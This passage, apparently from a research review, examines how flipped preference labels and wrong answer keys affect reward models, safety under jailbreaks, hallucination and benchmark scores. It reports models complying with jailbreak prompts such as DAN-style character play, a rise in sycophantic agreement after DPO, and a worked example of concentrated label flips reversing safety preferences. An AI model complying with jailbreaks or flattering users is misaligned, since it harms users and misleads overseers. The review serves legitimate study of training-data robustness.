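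The gold model's scores determined both the correct labels and the win rates, so the win rates measure helpfulness as that model scores it. The experiment didn't use Anthropic's harmlessness data or test whether the answers were true. T5-Large is tiny by 2026 standards, so the shape of the curve is probably a better guide to current models than the exact numbers.

### Reward models keep most rankings and lose confidence

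Also in 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on them. UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers, and LMSYS, where visitors to a website compared chatbots, are general datasets. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, also cover safety. They conclude that the reward models' performance was unaffected until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped.

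Their own figures are less reassuring. The table gives the share of its best pairwise accuracy that each reward model kept when 30 percent of the labels were flipped, with one column for each starting model:

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
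| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the loss look small because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model ordered 75 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs correctly with no labels flipped, and kept 84.9 percent of that accuracy, as Llama2-7B did, it would fall to about 64 percent. It would have lost 11 of its 25 points above chance. At TinyLlama-1B's 94.4 percent, it would have lost only 4.

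The losses on PKU-SafeRLHF are about as large as predicted by the rule that treats flipped labels as lost data. With 30 percent of labels flipped, each label carries about a sixth of its usual information, so the flips should do about as much harm as halving the dataset 2.6 times. Shen and colleagues measured an average gain of 2.4 to 4.7 percent from each doubling of this dataset, depending on the model. Losing 2.6 doublings should then reduce performance by roughly 6 to 12 percent, and the actual losses were 6 to 15 percent. The match is only rough, since the rule is exact only for near-even pairs and gains per doubling change with the size of the dataset.

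Llama2-7B kept less of its accuracy than the smaller TinyLlama-1B on all four datasets. This might be because larger networks can memorize individual labels more easily, though a model with higher peak accuracy also has more to lose. Llama2-7B-chat did best on HH-RLHF, but its developers had already trained it on many of that dataset's preferences with their original labels.

The reward models' scores changed even where their rankings held. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as you would expect when margins shrink. They moved fastest on HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on the original labels was overconfident, so this shift improved calibration. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086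 with 30 percent of labels flipped.

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two responses' reward scores, but that size matters in reinforcement learning. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same, a reward model whose scores are closer together changes the language model less, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

### Safety and other skills in one experiment

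Comparing safety with helpfulness across studies is risky because the datasets and models differ too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports several skills of the same reward model at each noise level. The paper is mainly about a loss function for graded preferences. HelpSteer2's labels have seven levels, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (much better), and the boundaries between levels are learned during training.

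To test this loss, they replaced between 25 and 100 percent of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. This is milder than flipping, because three in seven of the replaced labels still favor the better answer, three in seven favor the worse one, and one in seven becomes a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21 percent of all labels and turns another 7 percent into ties.

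They scored the resulting Llama-3.1-8B reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs with an agreed better answer. Guessing gets 50 percent:

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
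| 75% | 32% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 43% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

With half the labels replaced, accuracy on safety fell by only 2 points, and the model kept 95 percent of its lead over guessing. On Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and answers that differ in subtle ways, it kept 60 percent of its lead. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal, which is plausible because many of RewardBench's safety pairs contain a refusal and an answer that complies with a dangerous request. These are easy to tell apart, so a reward model needs few consistent labels to learn which to score higher.

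This fits Im and Li's finding that well-separated topics tolerate more flips. But the poorly separated topic in their experiment was also about safety. So greater contrast between the answers seems to make a preference more robust to flipped labels, and some safety questions have much less contrast than a plain choice between refusing and complying.

The safety score eventually fell too, to 74.3 percent when 75 percent of the labels were replaced, which reversed about a third of all labels. On RM-Bench, a second collection of pairs, safety fell from 87.3 to 82.6 percent with half the labels replaced, slightly more than chat did, but was still at 81.5 percent with three quarters replaced. RM-Bench can't show whether wrong labels hurt mathematics and code more than safety, because the model's scores on mathematics and code started close to chance.

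The reasoning scores are hard to trust. They fall by 18 points, recover by 10, and are still at 66.8 percent when the labels contain no information, so something other than the labels must be raising that last score. Reasoning scores also ranged from 72.6 to 88.1 percent in a separate test, where Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels up or down by a single level. Such a shift can create or break a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. Because the scores vary that much without any flips, the fall from 80.4 to 61.9 percent is weak evidence that random errors damage reasoning in particular. Chat Hard is better evidence of fragility because it fell at every step.

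In that separate test, the average RewardBench score was 84.6 percent even when every label was off by one level, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels. For this kind of benchmark, getting the strength of a preference slightly wrong seems to matter much less than getting its direction wrong.

All of these results are for one loss function, and Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test an ordinary reward model with the same noise. They also didn't use the noisy reward models to train a language model, so the safety column doesn't measure how often such a model would refuse a dangerous request.

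### Language models trained on noisy safety labels

Two papers from overlapping teams measure how noisy safety labels affect a language model's behavior. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SelectiveRM. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later method that uses a small set of clean labels. Each paper compares its method with ordinary training on the same noisy data.

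The labels here apply to single answers instead of pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 3, and the researchers reduced this to two classes before flipping some of the labels. In the SelectiveRM experiment, they flipped 20 percent of the labels in each class at random. In the CleanRM experiment, the chance of a flip depended on the score a separate model gave the answer, so the flips were not purely random. CleanRM's additional tests covered average flip rates from 5 to 20 percent.

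SelectiveRM tries to filter out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. It matches each labeled answer with the reward model's current predictions for answers of similar meaning. Each match gets a penalty, which is larger if the meanings are further apart or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method leaves the share of the data with the largest penalties unmatched, so those labels have no effect on training. The size of that share depends on an estimate of the noise rate. This works if most similar answers have correct labels, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if the errors form a pattern.

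CleanRM sets aside 5 percent of the training data with correct labels and uses them to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong. Write $\mu$ for the chance that a true 1 becomes a 0 and $\nu$ for the chance that a true 0 becomes a 1. The method first turns a recorded label $r$ into

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If both chances of a flip are 20 percent, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. An answer whose true label is 1 then averages $0.8 \times 1.33 - 0.2 \times 0.33 = 1$, as it would without any flips. CleanRM adjusts the estimated chances until these recovered labels match the clean ones on answers of similar meaning. It then trains the reward model with a loss corrected in the same way.

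In both papers, the researchers used the finished reward models to train language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Training lasted only 20 updates. Another language model then judged whether the answers to three sets of "jailbreaks" were safe. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, for example by asking it to play a character without rules.) The prompts came from HarmBench, from the toxicity part of a benchmark called FFT, and from DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. The scores are the percentage of safe answers:

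| Language model | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 72.7 | 21.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelectiveRM | 74.5 | 26.8 | 68.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Ordinary | 95.3 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | SelectiveRM | 96.5 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 66.5 | 28.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 79.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Ordinary | 52.2 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
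| LLaMA3.1-8B | CleanRM | 69.6 | 58.2 | 57.5 |

Every score is lower with the ordinary reward model, by 1 to 5 points in the SelectiveRM experiment and by 11 to 23 points in the CleanRM one. In one HarmBench example, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the ordinary reward model first refused a dangerous request, then carried it out in the voice of the character the prompt asked for. The model trained with SelectiveRM only refused.

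These comparisons don't include a language model trained on the original, unflipped labels, so they show how much a better method improved the scores but not how far the flips lowered them. If the improvement comes entirely from handling the wrong labels, it gives a rough minimum for the damage. But a new method may also help for other reasons, such as overfitting less in general, and then the improvement would overstate the damage.

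A better method explains only part of the larger gains in the second experiment. Pan and colleagues also tested SelectiveRM there, and it raised the FFT score by 14.5 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B in the original experiment. The language models, the judge and the way of flipping labels had all changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The choice of language model clearly matters a lot. With ordinary reward models trained on noisy labels, LLaMA2-7B gave safe answers to 95.3 percent of the HarmBench prompts and LLaMA3.1-8B to 52.2 percent.

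The same papers also report $R^2$ for the reward models themselves. This is the share of the variation in the clean test labels that a reward model's scores account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. As the flip rate rose from 5 to 20 percent, SelectiveRM's $R^2$ fell from 0.376 to 0.308 for helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, but only from 0.791 to 0.772 for severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. With ordinary training, $R^2$ would probably fall more on both.

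In the CleanRM experiment, ordinary training gave an $R^2$ of −0.187 on HelpSteer, which is worse than always predicting the average. CleanRM raised that to 0.343. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ordinary training reached 0.652 and CleanRM 0.803. So wrong labels seem to have hurt the helpfulness scores far more than the scores on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Flipped labels don't always reduce helpfulness this much. SelectiveRM's score on UltraFeedback's overall quality ratings, which aren't about safety, fell only from 0.474 to 0.461 over the same range of flips. The score fell most on HelpSteer, whose ratings were the hardest to predict even with few flips. This agrees with the RewardBench results, where the model kept more of its lead on clear contrasts than on subtle ones.

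### Honesty

None of the experiments so far tests whether a model's answers are true. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that removed wrong labels instead of adding them. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) worried that annotators often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. For example, an annotator might choose an answer that calls Sydney Australia's capital and most iconic city over one that just says "Canberra".

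They started with about 80,000 pairs from a public dataset, Skywork Reward-Preference, and had GPT-4o-mini mark every answer as factual or hallucinated (containing false or unsupported claims). To get enough pairs of each kind, they also had a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct answers. Where the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the labels. They call this correction "label flipping". The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

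Their full method also changes the DPO loss, so its headline results mix two effects. The fairest test of the labels is ordinary DPO with and without the repair. Chaduvula and colleagues report both for five models. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy:

| Model | Before DPO | DPO, original labels | DPO, repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|
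| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 |

With the original labels, DPO raised the hallucination rate in four of the five models. With the repaired labels, the rate was lower than with the original labels in all five, and none ended up noticeably worse than before DPO. The rates are all multiples of 0.2 percent, which suggests a test set of 500 prompts. If so, only the differences for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-7B are clearly larger than sampling error, although the lower rate in all five models is some evidence of a real effect.

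Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models and found that DPO with the original labels raised helpfulness in all seven but also raised the hallucination rate in five. This result is more worrying because a developer who checked only helpfulness would have concluded that the labels were fine.

These scores are imperfect evidence because GPT-4o-mini both decided which labels to repair and judged the results, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but its factuality scores could also reflect whether an answer was harmful. In one example, an answer that went along with a request to break into encrypted communications got 1 out of 10 for factual accuracy because it promoted something illegal, while a refusal got 9. Some of the improvement in "factuality" may therefore be an improvement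 in harmlessness.

TruthfulQA, an outside test whose questions invite common misconceptions, adds little evidence. Chaduvula and colleagues used 500 of its questions to test Qwen2.5-14B. After DPO with the original labels, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 47.2 percent, or by 14 questions, in the version with one correct option per question. It rose slightly, from 35.7 to 36.2 percent, in a version with several correct options. The full method reached 58.5 and 53.1 percent, but they report no TruthfulQA result for repaired labels alone.

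The flip rate in this experiment is unknown. Chaduvula and colleagues don't say how many pairs they repaired, but it can't be more than 20,000 of the 45,000, because only that many ended up with a factual answer chosen over a hallucinated one. The errors they repaired also weren't random. They favored answers that sounded good, which pushes a model steadily in one direction, unlike random flips.

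None of the studies in this section flips a known share of labels at random and then measures truthfulness. If a clear contrast between two answers protects a preference from flipped labels, honesty should be among the first qualities to decline, because a false answer can look almost exactly like a true one. This prediction still needs to be tested.

### The experiments side by side

| Study | Models | Labels changed | What fell | What held up |
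|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large, 770 million parameters | 5 to 50% wrong, in three ways | Win rate, slowly below 30% and by up to 20 to 30 points per 10 points of noise above 40% | Win rate still above 50% with 45% wrong |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models, 350 million to 7 billion parameters | 30% flipped | Pairwise accuracy, by 5 to 21% of its peak; confidence | Most rankings |
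| Afsharrad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 50% replaced at random, about 21% reversed | Chat Hard, from 72.8 to 63.6% | RewardBench safety, 89.7 to 87.8% |
| Pan and colleagues (SelectiveRM) | Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA2-7B | 20% flipped | Safety under jailbreaks, 1 to 5 points below SelectiveRM | Unknown without a clean-label run |
| Pan and colleagues (CleanRM) | Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3.1-8B | Flip chance varied by answer | Safety under jailbreaks, 11 to 23 points below CleanRM | Unknown without a clean-label run |
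| Chaduvula and colleagues | Five models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Existing errors repaired, number not reported | Factual accuracy, with 2 to 6 points more hallucination before the repair | Helpfulness, which rose even with the original labels |

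## What do capability benchmarks register when the training signal is wrong?

Developers usually run capability benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K on a model after preference tuning. Some benchmark scores hardly depend on the preference labels, so wrong labels can't lower them much. Developers therefore can't rely on these benchmarks as a substitute for rechecking the preference pairs.

### How far preference tuning moves benchmarks

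Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran DPO on the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with 14 different preference datasets. Tülu 2 had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They tested each of the 14 resulting models on 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill:

| Skill and benchmarks | Before DPO | Lowest of the 14 | Highest of the 14 |
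|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 |
| Reasoning (GSM8K, Big Bench Hard) | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+, MBPP+) | 45.1 | 37.7 | 46.6 |
| Instruction following (AlpacaEval, IFEval) | 44.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 56.6 | 54.7 | 69.3 |
| Safety (ToxiGen, XSTest) | 91.8 | 58.1 | 93.1 |

The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, with labels from human annotators, website votes and other AI models. All 14 models still scored within one point of each other on MMLU, but their safety scores differed by up to 35 points.

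*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar result for a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B. The model scored 40.6 percent on MMLU before DPO and between 40.2 and 41.8 percent after it, depending on which of five existing datasets it was trained on. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 38.1 to as much as 43.6 percent, so DPO can change scores on some tests with checkable answers more than on others.

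MMLU scores probably change so little because the benchmark mainly tests facts that a model learned in pretraining. Most preference pairs are about how to answer, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that tuning on them is better at teaching style than new facts.

Preference tuning can raise reasoning scores a lot when developers build the pairs for that purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes a method called delta learning. For each prompt, the developers took the chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B. The label therefore depends only on which model wrote the answer. For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, they added pairs that an AI judge had labeled. The scores before and after DPO were:

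| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 to 74.8 | 67.1 to 69.1 | 79.0 to 81.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 to 92.4 | 65.1 to 79.6 | 74.4 to 86.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 to 62.7 | 7.2 to 20.4 | 8.2 to 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 to 75.1 | 20.0 to 18.8 | 35.4 to 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a judge's preference) | 43.9 to 50.6 | 21.8 to 43.3 | 42.2 to 69.7 |
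| Safety | 65.8 to 67.7 | 89.5 to 89.9 | 92.1 to 88.9 |

The contrast between the two answers produced these gains. Training an early 7B Think model to imitate the chosen answers alone lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while using DPO to make it prefer those answers to the weak model's raised the average to 72.9. MMLU scores still changed by no more than three points in any of the three models in the table.

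### How much a flat score can tell a developer

A rough calculation shows how little wrong labels would change an MMLU score. Suppose randomly flipping a fraction $f$ of the labels shrinks a benchmark's gain from preference tuning by the same factor as the preferred response's lead in the labels, $1-2f$. Flipping 20 percent of the labels would then remove 40 percent of the gain. If tuning on clean labels raises MMLU by one point, the flips would lower the score by 0.4 points, which is about the standard error of a score on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The 12-point gain on MATH for Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B would shrink by about 5 points, which is much easier to detect.

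Real gains may not shrink in proportion, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An unchanged MMLU score is about equally likely with clean labels and with 20 percent of them flipped, and labels that carried no information might lower it by only a point. An unchanged score is therefore very weak evidence that the labels are correct.

Ivison and colleagues tuned Tülu 2 on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. With 20,465 comparisons from 2023, the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, but no other category fell. With 34,269 comparisons from 2024, safety fell to 58.1 and coding fell from 45.1 to 37.7, while MMLU and reasoning rose slightly, to 55.7 and 50.4. A developer who looked only at MMLU and GSM8K would probably have been pleased with the result.

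Nobody had flipped these labels. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the visitors generally preferred more toxic answers. If so, the labels recorded their real choices. But many of the labels were wrong for training a safe model. The damage also depended on the algorithm. With the 2023 comparisons, training through a reward model and PPO gave a safety score of 79.4 instead of 67.3, while the MMLU scores differed by only 0.2 points.

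Two papers on choosing safer training data also found that benchmark scores were insensitive to the choice. *DOG-DPO* (2026) introduces a method for selecting safety pairs for DPO. Two models tuned on the pairs it selected scored within 0.3 points on MMLU of the same models with no tuning, tuned on all the pairs, or tuned on pairs selected by other methods. For a third model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, every selection method, including random selection, lowered the score by about one point. Yet attacks on that model succeeded 12 to 430 times less often with the new method than with the others.

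*Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested removing training examples that seemed to weaken safety. One kind of jailbreak attack on a Qwen model succeeded 37 percent of the time after this removal, compared with 52 percent after removing random examples. The model's scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were 22.4 and 21.3 respectively, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Random removal is the fairer comparison because it alone raised the instruction-following score from 37.2 to 45.2. If the researchers had compared only with the full dataset, they might have credited that gain to safer data.

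Benchmark scores can also rise while a model gets worse in another way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, at each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training. The rate more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. The preference pairs the paper describes match those used for the Instruct model, whose MATH score rose by 14.5 points in the same stage and whose safety score rose slightly. Delta-learning pairs alone raised sycophancy more than pairs labeled by an AI judge, so some of the data designed to improve reasoning seem to have contributed to the sycophancy.

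None of these experiments reversed a known share of preference labels. Experiments that do usually report pairwise accuracy or a win rate. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), for example, DPO's pairwise accuracy fell from 63.6 to 55.2 percent as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40 percent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a win rate and pairwise accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on 19,852 pairs with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped. *SAFER* (2025) comes closer to measuring capability, because it reports safety and chat scores after targeted flips, but it tests reward models, which don't write answers to MMLU or GSM8K questions.

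A direct test would flip different known fractions of the preference labels, tune a language model on each version, and report each model's safety alongside its MMLU or GSM8K score. Published tests of this kind seem to be rare, so the evidence that these benchmarks fail to detect wrong labels is mostly indirect. The evidence is strong for MMLU, where many different datasets produced nearly the same score, and weaker for reasoning and coding.

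### When wrong preference labels could lower a benchmark

Any benchmark score will fall if training damages a model so badly that it can no longer write a usable answer. DPO can cause this damage even with correct labels, because its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between two answers, and that gap can grow while both answers become less likely. The model may then shift probability to text that appears in neither answer.

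*GroupDPO* (2026) reports what looks like an extreme case. The researchers tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B with a form of DPO that uses groups of eight answers. In one setting, the model scored 74.2 percent on MATH-500 after 200 training steps, but by step 1,139 it scored zero on that test and on five other mathematics tests. When the researchers added a term that keeps good answers likely, the model scored 85.8 percent on MATH-500 at the end of training. Reversed labels might cause a similar collapse if many of the rejected answers were garbled or cut short, because training would then directly favor broken text.

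Reversed labels should also lower benchmark scores when the pairs teach mathematics or code. If a script swapped the chosen and rejected answers in Olmo 3's delta-learning data, training would push the model towards the answers of Qwen3 0.6B and away from those of Qwen3 32B. The smaller model averages 35.1 on the ten benchmarks and the larger one averages 83.2, so a large drop in reasoning seems likely. Random swaps in a few percent of the pairs would be much harder to detect.

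Benchmark scores can also drop after DPO because of the training setup rather than the labels. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was trained on Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs and at first scored lower than before DPO. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its sub-networks, or experts. The report attributes the drop to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which was still running with settings meant for earlier stages of training. Turning it off reduced the share of tokens whose top expert changed during DPO from 54 percent to 5 percent, and the model kept its reasoning ability while its answers became more helpful.

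### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Developers now teach much of a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't use preference pairs. A program checks the model's answer against a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the reference answer is wrong, the model earns 1 for matching it and 0 for giving the correct answer. RLVR trains the same skill that the benchmark tests, so wrong reference answers should affect the score much more directly than wrong preference labels do.

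Earlier work had suggested that even a completely wrong answer key does little harm. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that about 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier dataset were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize the same answer in another format. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and Kang then trained, had written all of those answers.

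A model trained with a completely wrong answer key scored 8.6 to 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with a correct key, and 10.0 to 11.4 points lower on AIME (the paper gives two slightly different sets of results). Averaged over all the tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100 percent. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The steady decline as noise increased is better evidence than the 1.5-point loss, which could easily be chance because MATH-500 alone has a standard error of about 2 points and AIME has only 30 problems a year.

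The training reward was misleading. It averaged 149 percent higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, because the wrong answers came from the model itself and were easy for it to reproduce. Training also rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. On AIME, its average answer length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Ordinary human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

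### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, some of which reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40 percent of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed.

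Theory alone would not predict that collapse. Random reversals at rate $f$ multiply the useful part of the reward by $1-2f$. That factor was 0.4 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, so Llama did worse despite having the clearer signal.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as robust, because "robust" and "destructive" can describe losses of about the same size. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points to the reversed rewards, or about 5 percent of its 71-point gain. That loss looks small compared with where the model started. Zhu and Kang instead compare against training on a correct answer key. With half of the answers wrong, even the best of five modified algorithms finished more than 3 points below that baseline on MATH-500.

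The kind of error matters too. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lv and colleagues used random reversals, while Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes, which repeatedly reward the same bad habits. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong ones. Their Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers wrong. The researchers trained only on problems the model could already solve some of the time, which may have helped.

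Rahman and colleagues attributed a model's tolerance for wrong answers mainly to what it had learned before reinforcement learning. Llama models in mathematics and science, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles, did clearly worse once half the answers in the key were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whether the key was right or wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. After the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on examples of written-out reasoning, it could learn even from a key that was 70 percent wrong.

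It also matters whether errors affect whole questions or single attempts. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards for all attempts at up to 15 percent of the questions cost less than 2 points. Reversing 10 percent of individual attempts cost 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's arithmetic suggests a reason, because it scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question:

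$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 16 times out of 16. Reversing all 16 rewards leaves them equal, at zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. Reversing just one reward gives that attempt a score of about −3.9 and the other 15 a score of about +0.26 each, so the update strongly penalizes one correct answer. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions, so their result doesn't show that Qwen would tolerate 40 percent errors on individual attempts.

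Training settings explain some of the remaining differences. El Mansouri and colleagues, also in the review, found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, penalized movement away from the starting model, and left out clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. Restoring clipping raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence also covers a narrow range of models.

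A benchmark score can even rise when the rewards are completely wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct rewards, random rewards, and rewards for incorrect answers. They trained separate models on mathematics and on logic puzzles, and tested the latter on Big Bench Hard among other benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Big Bench Hard | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, Big Bench Hard |
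|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| Random | 57.5 | 32.7 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| For incorrect answers | 57.0 | 30.3 | 26.4 | 30.2 |

Rewarding Qwen for incorrect answers raised its MATH-500 score by 16 points. Rewarding it only for the format of its answers raised the score by 14.5 points, so much of the improvement may have come from using existing skills more consistently. Qwen had probably also seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that leaked problems aren't the main cause, because random rewards also raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 53.6 on a set of invented arithmetic operations that showed no sign of leakage.

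A developer who saw a model's MATH-500 score rise from 40.8 to 57.0 would have little reason to suspect that the rewards were wrong. Only a comparison with a model trained on correct rewards would show that the score could have risen another 14 points.

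## What changes when the wrong labels fall on one kind of example?

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, 5,000 of them about harmful requests. The import script misreads one of the data files and reverses 3,000 labels, all on pairs about harmful requests. The flip rate is 3 percent for the whole dataset but 60 percent for harmful requests, which is above the one-half limit.

If 90 percent of annotators prefer the safe answer to a typical harmful request, that answer still gets about 88 percent of the labels when 3,000 reversals are scattered over the whole dataset. It gets only 42 percent when all 3,000 fall on the 5,000 harmful requests. Training then teaches the model to prefer the harmful answer to those requests, while it still learns to prefer the right answer on the other 95,000 pairs, where no labels were reversed.

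Pan and colleagues show that the error rate for each kind of example determines how much weight its wrong labels have in the expected training loss. If 60 percent of the labels for one kind are wrong, the wrong labels have one and a half times the weight of the right ones for that kind, however clean the rest of the dataset is.

The smaller the group, the fewer flips it takes to reverse what the model learns about it. In the example, flipping 2,500 labels on harmful requests would make that group's labels useless, and flipping any more would make them misleading. If harmful requests made up 1 percent of the dataset instead of 5 percent, their labels would become useless at an overall flip rate of 0.5 percent.

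Even fewer errors are needed to produce an even split if they all favor the same kind of answer. In the calculation so far, the script reverses labels on harmful requests at random, so some of its mistakes turn a vote for the harmful answer into a vote for the safe one. If it only reversed votes for the safe answer, 2,000 reversals would reduce that answer's 4,500 votes to 2,500, an even split. On closer questions, where only 60 percent of annotators prefer the safe answer, 500 reversals would be enough, or 10 percent of the group and 0.5 percent of the dataset.

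*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about annotators whose condition while labeling shifts their judgment in a consistent direction. In its example, the chance of preferring one answer moves from 50 to 53 percent, a score difference of only 0.12 under the Bradley-Terry model. But if the same shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, the reward model learns to favor that kind of answer throughout the class. Random flips can't do this, because they leave a 50 percent chance at 50 percent.

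### Reversing the pairs that teach safety

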